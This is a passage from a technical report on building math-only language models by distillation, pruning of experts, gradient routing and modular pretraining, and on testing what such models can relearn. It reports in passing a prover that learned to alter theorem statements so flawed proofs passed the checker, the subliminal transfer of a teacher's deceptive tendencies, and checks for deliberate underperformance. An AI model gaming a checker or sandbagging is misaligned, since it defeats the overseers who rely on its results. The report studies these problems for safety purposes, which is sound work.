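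AlphaProof is a much larger system from Google DeepMind that uses the same kind of search as NanoProof. Its results suggest that practice can greatly improve a system's mathematical skill. By Kripner and Straka's account, its developers spent 10 days of chip time on base training, 100,000 on translating problems into Lean and 80,000 on reinforcement learning. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems for them. Base training was a tiny part of AlphaProof's total chip time, though this doesn't show that the system is narrow.

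NanoProof is a useful comparison for math-only models extracted from general ones, because it was not extracted itself. If an extracted model relearned chemistry much faster than a network like NanoProof learned it, the extracted model had probably kept some knowledge of chemistry. The comparison would need a network larger than NanoProof but trained in the same way, since size also affects how fast a model learns. Kripner and Straka tested NanoProof only on MiniF2F, so its non-mathematical ability is unknown. It probably has some, because web text about mathematics also contains English, code and some science.

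### What a student learns from flawed proofs

A student model can improve even when some of the proofs it imitates are wrong. Qu and colleagues deliberately kept incorrect proofs in QED-Nano's training data, because they might still teach the model how to write a proof. Leang and colleagues didn't have Lean check the two million proofs that Pythagoras-Prover wrote for its own training. In a random sample of 2,000, Lean accepted 87.8 percent, which suggests that about one in eight was invalid. The small model's MiniF2F score still rose from 79.1 percent after the first imitation stage to 86.1 percent after the full training. Invalid training proofs are tolerable for a prover because Lean rejects any mistakes in the final output.

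Errors in the checking itself are more serious. During development, NanoProof found 12 false proofs that an older version of a tool for running Lean accepted, because the tool had not passed every step to Lean's core checker. Kripner and Straka fixed the problem and now verify every finished proof separately. Leang and colleagues had a related problem when they checked the proof but not the statement it was meant to prove, and the model learned to change the statement until its flawed proof worked. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a narrow prover can learn to exploit a faulty checker just as a general one can. A user of a math-only model has to set the theorem statement independently and run the complete proof through Lean itself.

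### Whether mathematical text alone is enough

The cleanest version of this method would train a newly initialized student only on mathematics, but the student might not learn. In the toy parity task of Michaud and colleagues, none of 40 networks learned the sixteen-position problem when trained on it alone, whereas 27 of 40 learned it when the training also included its four components.

The components helped so much because the small problems let the network find the bits that matter four at a time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 of the 64 random bits, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. On the full problem, a network that finds 15 of the 16 right bits still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

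Networks with two hidden layers could then combine the four answers in the second layer, and they learned much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the problem, even though they had no second layer to combine the answers. Broad training therefore helped in some way that doesn't depend on a second layer.

The extra data consisted entirely of pieces of the hard problem, so the result doesn't imply that a prover must learn unrelated subjects. For mathematics, the most obvious counterparts are arithmetic, algebra and short proofs, which a math-only training set can include. Pythagoras-Prover trained on easy problems first, then medium ones, then hard ones. Many of the easy problems were simplified versions of problems on which earlier attempts had failed. It is harder to tell whether advanced mathematics also depends on skills from elsewhere,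 such as following a long argument in English or keeping track of variables in a program. Michaud and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a domain that doesn't need broad text. NanoProof shows that a network can learn to solve high-school competition problems from a narrow base, but it doesn't reach the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How mathematical training changes other abilities

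If a student starts from a general model, mathematical training might at least make it forget other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model not yet trained to answer questions. One copy was trained to imitate the larger Qwen3-32B's solutions to math problems, using only solutions with correct answers. Another was trained on the same kind of problems with a reward for correct answers. Neither copy was trained on anything else. The table shows the scores in percent.

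| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
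| CoQA (answering questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The science score rose by at least 13 points with both methods, although the training contained only mathematics. Longer reasoning is a plausible cause, since it also seemed to help pruned models with science questions. Part of the rise may have come simply from the training making the model better at using knowledge it already had, or at giving answers in the expected form. The original model scored very low on planning, and math problems are unlikely to have taught it to plan. Both explanations are a problem for a math-only model, because residual capability outside mathematics has increased.

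Huan and colleagues summarise such changes with a transferability index:

TI = 100 · (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the original score. On tests that need little reasoning, such as IFEval and CoQA, the index was −41 after imitation and +29 after reinforcement learning. But one very low starting score can dominate an average of relative gains. After imitation, essentially all of the average gain on the other reasoning tests comes from the planning test, and the average relative change on the remaining three is about zero.

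Imitation therefore narrows a model more than reinforcement learning does, and Huan and colleagues found that it also changes the model's internal activity more. They count the lost abilities as damage, but the losses would be welcome in a math-only model. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked more closely at similar models and found that the losses are not confined to other subjects. They tested five basic skills, including calculation, recalling facts and working through every possible case. Reinforcement learning kept the skills balanced. Imitation greatly improved one or two of them, but others could fall below their original level, including listing cases, which a prover needs to do.

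The pattern also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests their scores moved in opposite directions. Training the models to imitate solutions by Qwen3-32B made Gemma worse on every kind of test outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B kept or improved some of its knowledge and planning. The researchers think this is because Qwen3-32B's way of solving problems is closer to Qwen3-14B's own. A developer therefore can't assume that mathematical training will remove a given ability from one model because it did in another.

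### Why forgetting may not be removal

Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation of how reinforcement learning makes a model forget. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the most training problems, and this preference carries over to other problems that look similar to the model. Under simplifying assumptions, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

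P = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, S is the set of strategies that training has favoured, and M is the set that works on the new problem.

Suppose the original model approaches a chemistry question with strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and only B and C work. It then has a 50 percent chance of choosing a strategy that works. If mathematical training makes the model use only A and B, in the same ratio as before, that chance falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. It falls to zero if the model uses only A, and rises to 100 percent if it uses only B and C. Mathematical training can therefore weaken or strengthen the model's performance in chemistry without adding or removing any chemical knowledge.

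The measurements partly fit this account. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 240 questions before and after the mathematical training and collected 16 answers to each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or the original model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in the sample.

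If the theory is right, an ability that seems to have disappeared after reinforcement learning may still be in the weights, and a little training could make the model choose the right strategy again. In the theory, imitation suppresses strategies more thoroughly than reinforcement learning does, because only those the teacher demonstrated survive. But imitation also mainly changes which strategy the model chooses, and Lee and colleagues' first student relearned Korean quickly after imitating a teacher with no Korean. No one has run a relearning test on Pythagoras-Prover or QED-Nano, so how much they would recover is unknown.

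### What else the teacher's outputs can carry

A student that starts from random weights has none of the general model's knowledge, and filtering the teacher's text removes anything that is visibly not mathematics. Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, which is a reason to doubt that such filtering is enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which a developer tells a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. The output contains only numbers, but a student trained on it sometimes comes to prefer cats as well.

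The explanation by Cloud and colleagues depends on the student and the teacher having the same starting weights. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change δ in its weights. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs for the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

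δ · (JᵀJδ) = ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher moves the student toward the teacher's change or leaves it where it is along that direction. If the student has different starting weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two J's, and the overlap can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which fits this account.

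Later work suggests that different starting weights may not fully protect the student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, pretraining text, size and architecture of base language models, and found that teacher and student do not have to share any of them for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. If so, a student that trains all its weights from scratch should be at less risk. The two papers are hard to reconcile, and it would be premature to rely on either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so checking it for one preference may miss others.

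Mathematics is no safer in this respect than other text, since sequences of numbers were enough to pass a preference from teacher to students. But these experiments don't show that a teacher's proofs could give a fresh student a useful knowledge of chemistry, which contains far more information than a preference for one animal. The more realistic concern is that a teacher's undesirable tendency, such as deceiving users, could survive in a model that seems purely mathematical. The risk is probably greatest in methods that keep some of the teacher's weights, including UNDO. Lee and colleagues tested whether unwanted skills came back after UNDO, but not whether preferences had passed to the student.

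QED-Nano and its teacher come from different companies, so the original explanation predicts little transfer between them. Training on human-written Mathlib proofs or with rewards from Lean requires no teacher, although the problems may still come from one. NanoProof, for example, was trained on statements that language models had translated into Lean.

### The gap between small provers and general models

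The best small provers solve most high-school competition problems but remain far behind general models on large projects. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of Claude agents under one researcher. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the agents' platform, the work took 11 days. It required 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib has. Two months later, Williams reported that Claude had produced an even longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had no known proof to follow.

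Scores on competition problems are a poor guide to how far a small prover is from such a project. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that benchmark results, complete formalisation projects and new research are different kinds of achievement, not steps on a single scale. Benchmark theorems are already written in Lean, whereas much of the work in a large project is choosing definitions, stating thousands of intermediate theorems that fit together, and tracking what remains to be proved. Even Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after switching to a platform with a shared map of theorem statements, which showed each agent what to prove next.

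Small provers also fall well short on harder individual problems. PutnamBench has 672 problems from an American competition for university students. The 32-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 of them (14 percent) with 2,048 attempts each, the best result for an open prover when Leang and colleagues published it. These problems are still far below the level of research mathematics. Additional attempts bring diminishing returns. On MiniF2F, raising the number of attempts from 32 to 2,048 increased the small version's score from 86.1 to 89.8 percent, only nine more problems. In a project with 29,500 intermediate theorems, a prover that failed on 10 percent would leave nearly 3,000 unproved, and one unproved theorem can be enough to block the main result.

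The organisation of the Fermat project nevertheless suggests a role for small provers. Once a shared map contains a precise statement and the theorems its proof may use, proving it is a self-contained task, and Lean can check the result. A math-only model could prove the easier statements while a general model or human mathematicians planned the project. The system would still include a general model, but its part could be limited to writing definitions and statements, which people would have to review anyway. No group has reported a project of this size that used small provers this way, and any statements the small provers failed to prove would still go back to a stronger model.

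## Retraining so that mathematics sits in a detachable module

Pruning, expert selection and circuit extraction all search a finished network for its mathematical parts. These parts are hard to isolate because ordinary training does nothing to keep skills separate. A developer who is willing to retrain the model can assign each skill a place in advance. Researchers have used this approach to build models from which they can later delete biology or cybersecurity, and it works well for that. But the detachable modules in these designs rely on a general core that is left behind when they are removed, and a math module would rely on it too.

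### How gradient routing works

Training alternates between two passes. In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program calculates the gradient of the loss for every weight, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed changing only the backward pass, by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update of weight i on text x is

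θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

where η is the learning rate and mᵢ(x) is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.2 and η is 0.1. A text that may change the weight moves it to 0.48, and any other text leaves it at 0.50. The weight takes part in the prediction either way. Routing controls where a network stores what it learns from a text, but the whole network still reads the text.

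Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Such a split doesn't arise by itself, since a network trained on only one group of digits can rebuild the other group fairly well.

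They then trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons, routed tokens from the forest stories to them, deleted those neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. When every forest story was labeled, a model trained without those stories was the most resistant to relearning. When some forest stories were unlabeled, routing worked better than filtering out the labeled ones, although the routed model got worse at other stories.

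Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled forest stories creates neurons that help predict forests. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the error there, which leaves less error to train the rest of the network to do the same. In another experiment, they routed only the token for "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", which they had never routed.

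Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "DNA" and "influenza" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model had evidently come to depend on them. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two biology examples, the model had recovered less fully on biology, where the loss was still 0.18 higher, than on web text, where it was only 0.03 higher.

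### Practising the deletion during training

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by training the model to work without the part they meant to delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. It then treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
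|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | The reserved part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. The model has already been trained with that part at zero on the text in the second row.

The method also masks the gradients of the weights. The earlier version masked the gradients of the neurons' outputs instead, which blocked gradients that earlier layers needed and still let unwanted text change the weights that carry those outputs to the rest of the network.

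Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles (weak filtering) and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well (strict filtering). At the same loss on general subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. Apparently much of the biology in medical articles was stored in the reserved part of the model, while some of the medicine was stored outside it. The masked model needed 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general loss.

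The removal was also hard to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture containing biology, the masked and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps to reach the biology loss of an unfiltered model, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training, took only 50. Some of the masked model's resistance may reflect its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues started a weakly filtered model from an earlier checkpoint that matched the masked model's general loss, the two models recovered at a similar rate in the later stages.

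Absorption seems to get stronger with model size, at least in small models. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Smaller models leaked more. Absorption could help with mathematical text, which often contains some unlabelled physics or finance.

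### Detachable modules in GRAM

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects and to larger models. It is the method of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, and it adds one small MLP per special subject beside the main MLP in each layer. The layer's output is

output = core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router, and the label on each batch of text determines what runs and what learns.

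- **General text.** The core runs and learns. On some batches, chosen with a probability called core robustness, one random module runs and learns with it.
- **Text on a special subject.** The core and the module for that subject both run. The module always learns, while the core learns only with a probability called auxiliary spread.

After training, a developer switches off the modules for unwanted subjects and keeps the rest. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, and switching on several modules together works well even though the model never trained that way. Filtering the training data instead would take a separate training run for each combination.

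The two probabilities control how separate the core and the modules stay. If a random module runs on every general batch, the core comes to depend on the modules and does badly when all of them are off. If the core learns from every special batch, it picks up much of what the modules were meant to hold.

### The compute ratio

The researchers measure ability by comparing each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because later improvements in loss cost much more computation than earlier ones. They therefore convert each loss into the amount of baseline training that would produce it. If Lᵢ(s) is the baseline's loss on subject i after s training steps, the compute ratio of a model M is

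CR(M, i) = Lᵢ⁻¹(loss of M on i) / Lᵢ⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on i)

Here Lᵢ⁻¹ gives the number of steps the baseline took to reach a particular loss. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. To get a smooth curve, the researchers fit Lᵢ(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α), where A, s₀ and α are constants.

One experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. In one configuration, the researchers kept the module for stories about alien encounters and switched off the one for deadline stories. The compute ratio was 0.99 for alien stories and 0.61 for deadline stories. For a model trained on data with the deadline stories filtered out, the ratios were 0.99 and 0.65.

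If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, a compute ratio of 0.61 means that the GRAM model predicts deadline stories as well as the baseline did after 6,100 steps. A small difference in loss can produce this ratio. With invented values of α = 0.1, s₀ = 0 and a final baseline loss of 1.50, a model with a loss of 1.576 has a compute ratio of (1.50 / 1.576)¹⁰ = 0.61. A loss 5 percent higher than the baseline's is therefore equivalent to 39 percent less training.

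A model that has lost the topic of deadlines could still score 0.61 on deadline stories, because they use the same words, grammar and kinds of character as every other story, and the model learns these from the other 47 topics. The researchers suggest that in small models most of the improvement on any subject comes from this general knowledge of language. Only a small part of the loss on a deadline story depends on knowing about deadlines. The fair standard for a removed topic is therefore the filtered model's 0.65, not zero.

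When given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model with the alien module writes about a small glowing alien. If the module is turned off, the model still writes an equally fluent story, but about tiny robots working in the fields.

GRAM's core was a little weaker in general, with a ratio of 0.94 on ordinary topics compared with 0.96 for filtering, so its lower score on the removed topic doesn't mean that it removed that topic more thoroughly. Averaged over all the removed topics, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.78. After a little fine-tuning on those topics, their ratios rose to 0.86 and 0.87, while that of a model trained with ordinary unlearning rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

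### From stories to dangerous subjects

The same researchers then used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as special subjects, each making up 0.25 percent of the training text. They trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, presumably because a larger model gets more of its improvement from specialised knowledge that general text doesn't supply. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters are less certain because the researchers trained each of those models only once.

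GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when half the training text had no labels. GRAM ran and trained every module on the unlabelled text, while filtering had to treat all of it as general. In this setting, the compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

When the data was completely labelled, a simpler method did about as well as gradient routing. The researchers trained a core on general text only, froze it, and added a LoRA adapter for each special subject. A developer with well-labelled data and only one subject to keep may therefore not need gradient routing. But the adapters also work only on top of the general core.

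### Why a math module cannot leave its core

GRAM could probably give a general model a mathematics module. Switching that module off would produce a model that is bad at mathematics, which is the opposite of the goal. Switching off every other module would leave the mathematics module and the core, which contains everything the model learned from general web text and code, so the result would still be a general model, but without four special subjects.

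Deleting the core as well would leave almost nothing that works. In GRAM, the core includes all the attention heads and the embeddings, so a module alone could not take in tokens or move information between them. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has only 49 million parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, the reserved part is even smaller, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer.

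The module would also be poorly suited to working alone. The core always runs beside it during training on its subject, so the module learns to add what the core's output lacks, and nothing in the training pushes it to learn what the core already does. In mathematics, the core might parse the problem, keep track of the variables and handle the algebra, while the module supplies facts about, say, finite groups.

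DEMix, an older method, was the one design in the story experiment without a shared core MLP. It gives each subject its own expert of equal size and runs one expert at a time, though all the experts share attention heads. Its compute ratio on the special topics was 0.18. The researchers attribute this low ratio to each expert having to learn basic language by itself from a small share of the stories. One special expert, running alone, got stuck repeating that time was running out.

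This result is a reason for caution but isn't conclusive for mathematics, because mathematical text is far more plentiful than children's stories about deadlines. NanoProof trained on 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code, 250 times as much text as each special subject supplied to the 800-million-parameter GRAM model. But scarce data can't fully explain the result, since the expert for the 44 ordinary topics had most of the stories and the overall ratio on those topics was still only 0.25.

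### Choosing experts for a whole document

A mixture-of-experts model could have a much smaller always-on core, since most of its parameters are in experts that a developer can delete. But the experts in existing models only partly specialize by subject. Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo instead train experts on separate domains, such as mathematics and code, and merge them into one model. *EMO* (2026), an announcement by the Allen Institute for AI, points out that this requires domain labels for the training text, and that it is unclear which experts should handle a domain nobody planned for. Unplanned domains matter little to a team that only wants mathematics. A bigger problem for that team is that Branch-Train-MiX starts each expert from a copy of the same general model, so its mathematics expert inherits general knowledge.

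Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found a way to separate the experts without labels. Text in a single document usually has a single subject, so they make all its tokens share a limited pool of experts. For each document, the training program

1. averages the router's probabilities for each expert over all the tokens,
2. puts the d experts with the highest averages into the document's pool, and
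3. lets each token choose its active experts only from that pool.

Suppose a model has ten experts, each document is assigned a pool of four, and each token uses two. Every token in an article about algebra then uses two experts from the same four. Other algebra articles tend to get a similar pool, so those experts are trained on a lot of algebra. The researchers varied the pool size d at random from document to document, because a model trained with a fixed size worked well only when they kept that number of experts.

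Mixture-of-experts training also needs a rule that spreads the work over all the experts, and this rule can conflict with the pools. If it is applied to a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens toward many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead applied it across many documents, so different documents used different experts.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active for each token, and 128 experts per layer. It was trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers compared it with an ordinary model of the same design trained on the same text. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version of it, they kept only the experts that the router used most for that subject. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy in percentage points.

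| Experts kept | EMO | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 128 (25%) | 1 | 10 |
| 16 of 128 (12.5%) | 3 | 15 |

Both complete models score only about 42 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25. A 10-point drop therefore removes more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and a 15-point drop removes most of it.

When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, while the ordinary model's matched types of word, such as prepositions and definite articles. Every document contains prepositions, so in the ordinary model every subject needs the preposition experts. EMO's separation by subject was weak in the early layers and clearer in the later ones, so even a subject-specific set of experts probably handles much general processing in the early layers.

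### What EMO shows about mathematics

EMO is poor at mathematics. The complete model solves 12.0 percent of GSM8K's grade-school problems, compared with 13.9 percent for the ordinary model. EMO solves 11.7 percent with 32 experts, 12.2 percent with 16, and 6.9 percent with eight. After fine-tuning on the same kind of problem, the 16-expert version reaches 28.3 percent and the complete model 27.8 percent. So 16 experts, an eighth of the total, preserve all of EMO's mathematical ability, but that ability is far too small to show whether the same would hold for a model that writes proofs.

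Choosing the experts is easy. A single test question with a few worked examples is enough to identify a good set, and EASY-EP does no better than selecting experts by how much the router uses them.

We don't yet know what a mathematics version of EMO can do outside mathematics, because Wang, Bhagia and Min tested each set of experts only on the subject they had chosen it for. The nearest evidence is from the miscellaneous questions that MMLU files under "other". On these, versions with 32 or eight experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat such models on ordinary subjects. The researchers infer that EMO's skills are localised, since miscellaneous questions need many different groups of experts. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well the mathematics experts would do on medicine, for example. Ai2 has released EMO and the ordinary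 model, so anyone could keep the mathematics experts and test them on medical questions with little effort.

EMO also keeps an always-on core, made up of the attention heads, the embeddings and one shared expert per layer, but this core is small. The model has 14 billion parameters, and about one billion are active when eight of its 128 experts are in use, so the experts must hold more than nine-tenths of the total. A version with 16 experts therefore has roughly 2 billion parameters, most of them in experts the developer chose for the subject. That is much closer to a math-only model than a GRAM core with a module attached is.

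### Making a trained model modular

Few developers would pay to train a strong model from scratch just to get a math-only version. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore also took an ordinary mixture-of-experts model already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document pools only during a final phase of 50 billion tokens. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent, without fine-tuning.

| Experts kept | EMO from the start | Document pools in the final phase only |
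|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With a quarter of the experts, the converted model lost 3.5 points, while an ordinary model lost about ten. A final training phase that used 5 percent as much text as the main one therefore produced much of the benefit. On GSM8K, the converted model scored 13.0 percent with all its experts, 11.3 percent with 32 and 9.9 percent with 16.

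This is the paper's most relevant result for extraction because it starts from an existing general model. A team could briefly train a strong open model with the document pools and then keep only the mathematics experts. But a finished model has already spread each subject over many experts, and there is no evidence that a short phase of extra training removes the old knowledge from the experts the team keeps. The model could become easier to cut down while its mathematics experts still hold knowledge of other subjects.

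### Why ordinary experts failed here but not in DeepSeek-R1

Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training and that choosing experts afterwards isn't a substitute. The results of Dong and colleagues seem to contradict this. DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for modularity, yet they deleted half of its experts without any measurable loss on contest mathematics.

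Part of the difference comes from the number of experts kept. When Dong and colleagues kept half of the experts, choosing them separately for each domain, DeepSeek-R1's average over eight tests fell only from 67.2 to 66.6. When they kept a quarter, it fell to 45.2, a bigger drop than that of EMO's ordinary counterpart. The finance score fell from 82.1 to 33.9, but scores fell by only about four points on AIME 2024 and three on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. So at the same fraction, DeepSeek-R1 also does much worse in some domains, but not in mathematics or science.

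The method for choosing experts also matters. With a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's experts, EASY-EP preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, but keeping the experts that the router used most often gave 0 percent on AIME 2024. The main EMO comparison chose experts by router probabilities, which may have understated how well the ordinary model could perform. Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried EASY-EP on the ordinary model. This improved results for the larger sets of experts, but performance still dropped sharply as the sets got smaller.

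The remaining difference probably comes from the models themselves. DeepSeek-R1 is nearly 50 times as large as EMO and has twice as many experts per layer. Dong and colleagues suggest that some experts can specialise in subjects when there are so many narrow ones, whereas experts in models with only a few per layer mostly respond to syntax. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model trained extensively on mathematics, and Dong and colleagues calibrated on its own long solutions. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

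Wang, Bhagia and Min's conclusion is therefore too strong for mathematics in very large models, where choosing experts after training can work. But the math version of DeepSeek-R1 kept half of the experts and much of the model's ability in programming and science. Training a model of that size with EMO's method might allow a smaller selection of experts that is more specific to mathematics, though no one has tried it.

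### A design with a minimal core

A math module needs a core, but a developer could reverse the usual arrangement by making general knowledge detachable and keeping only what mathematics requires in the core. Existing methods suggest the following design.

1. Sort the training text into mathematics, supporting text and everything else. Supporting text would include plain English, arithmetic, elementary logic and perhaps simple programs.
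2. Build a small core with its own attention heads, a large mathematics module, and a large outside module that also has its own attention heads.
3. On supporting text, run and train only the core. On mathematics, run and train the core and the mathematics module.
4. On everything else, run the whole network but train only the outside module.
5. After training, delete the outside module and run the other two parts alone.

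The outside module never runs during mathematical training, so the mathematics can't come to depend on it. Shilov and colleagues take the same precaution when they switch off the reserved part on other subjects. The outside module can use the core and the mathematics module, but neither of them can use the outside module.

In the strict version, the parts that are kept learn only from mathematics and supporting text, so they end up much like a model trained on filtered data. They would be about as safe as that model, but no better at mathematics. If advanced mathematics needs broad training, this design fails for the same reason as training on mathematics alone. Its advantage would be that the same run also produces a general model, though it would need much more computation.

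Mathematics can benefit from broad text only if the developer lets some of that text update the core. GRAM has a similar setting, auxiliary spread, which controls how often text on special topics may update the core. In the story experiment, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the core's compute ratio on ordinary topics from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. After a little fine-tuning, the ratio on removed topics was 0.78 with a spread of 0 and 0.97 with a spread of 1, so the setting that taught the core most also left the removed topics almost completely recoverable. The numbers may differ for mathematics, but the trade-off is the same, because whatever the core learns from broad text stays in the extracted model.

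Choosing the core's training text by content is probably better than letting in a random fraction of all the text. In Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, the extra problems that made the hard problem learnable were components of it. If advanced mathematics also depends mainly on a few simpler skills, such as following a long argument or keeping track of variables, supporting text could teach those skills without teaching virology. The skills would still help the model reason about virology if someone put the facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their own models to share this weakness with filtered models.

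If unlabelled text trains every part of the model, the outside module can absorb physics or finance that appears in mathematical documents. But it might also absorb some mathematics, which would be lost when that module is removed. Running the outside module only on text that is clearly not mathematical avoids this loss but gives up the protection against bad labels.

No one has built a model like this, and the published experiments are a long way from it. Most of them removed no more than a fifth of the training text, whereas a math-only model requires removing most of it. Shilov and colleagues and the GRAM researchers mainly measured prediction loss, which is a poor guide to whether a model can finish a proof. The GRAM researchers also don't know whether their separation survives later training, which matters because today's provers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Somewhat encouragingly,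 Ward, Hu and colleagues have since routed gradients during reinforcement learning in a model with 8 billion parameters and during supervised fine-tuning in one with 32 billion (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026).

A small experiment could test the main assumption by training three networks of about NanoProof's size: one on mathematics and supporting text alone, one with the strict design, and one that lets some broad text into the core. The assumption would hold only if the third network, with its outside module removed, proved clearly more theorems than the first. Otherwise, the broad text would have added no mathematical ability that remained after the removal, and it would be better to train the small network directly.

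## Testing what the extracted model can still do or relearn

No extraction method guarantees that the unwanted abilities are gone, so a team has to test the finished model. A sensible order is:

1. List the skills that must be absent and the mathematics that must remain.
2. Measure what the model can do as it stands.
3. Fine-tune copies of the model on the unwanted skills and measure how fast those skills return.
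4. Check whether the model underperforms on purpose.
5. Combine the model with other models and tools, and measure again.

The team should commit to the tests and stopping rules before seeing any results, because it is tempting to stop testing once a model appears harmless.

### The list of skills

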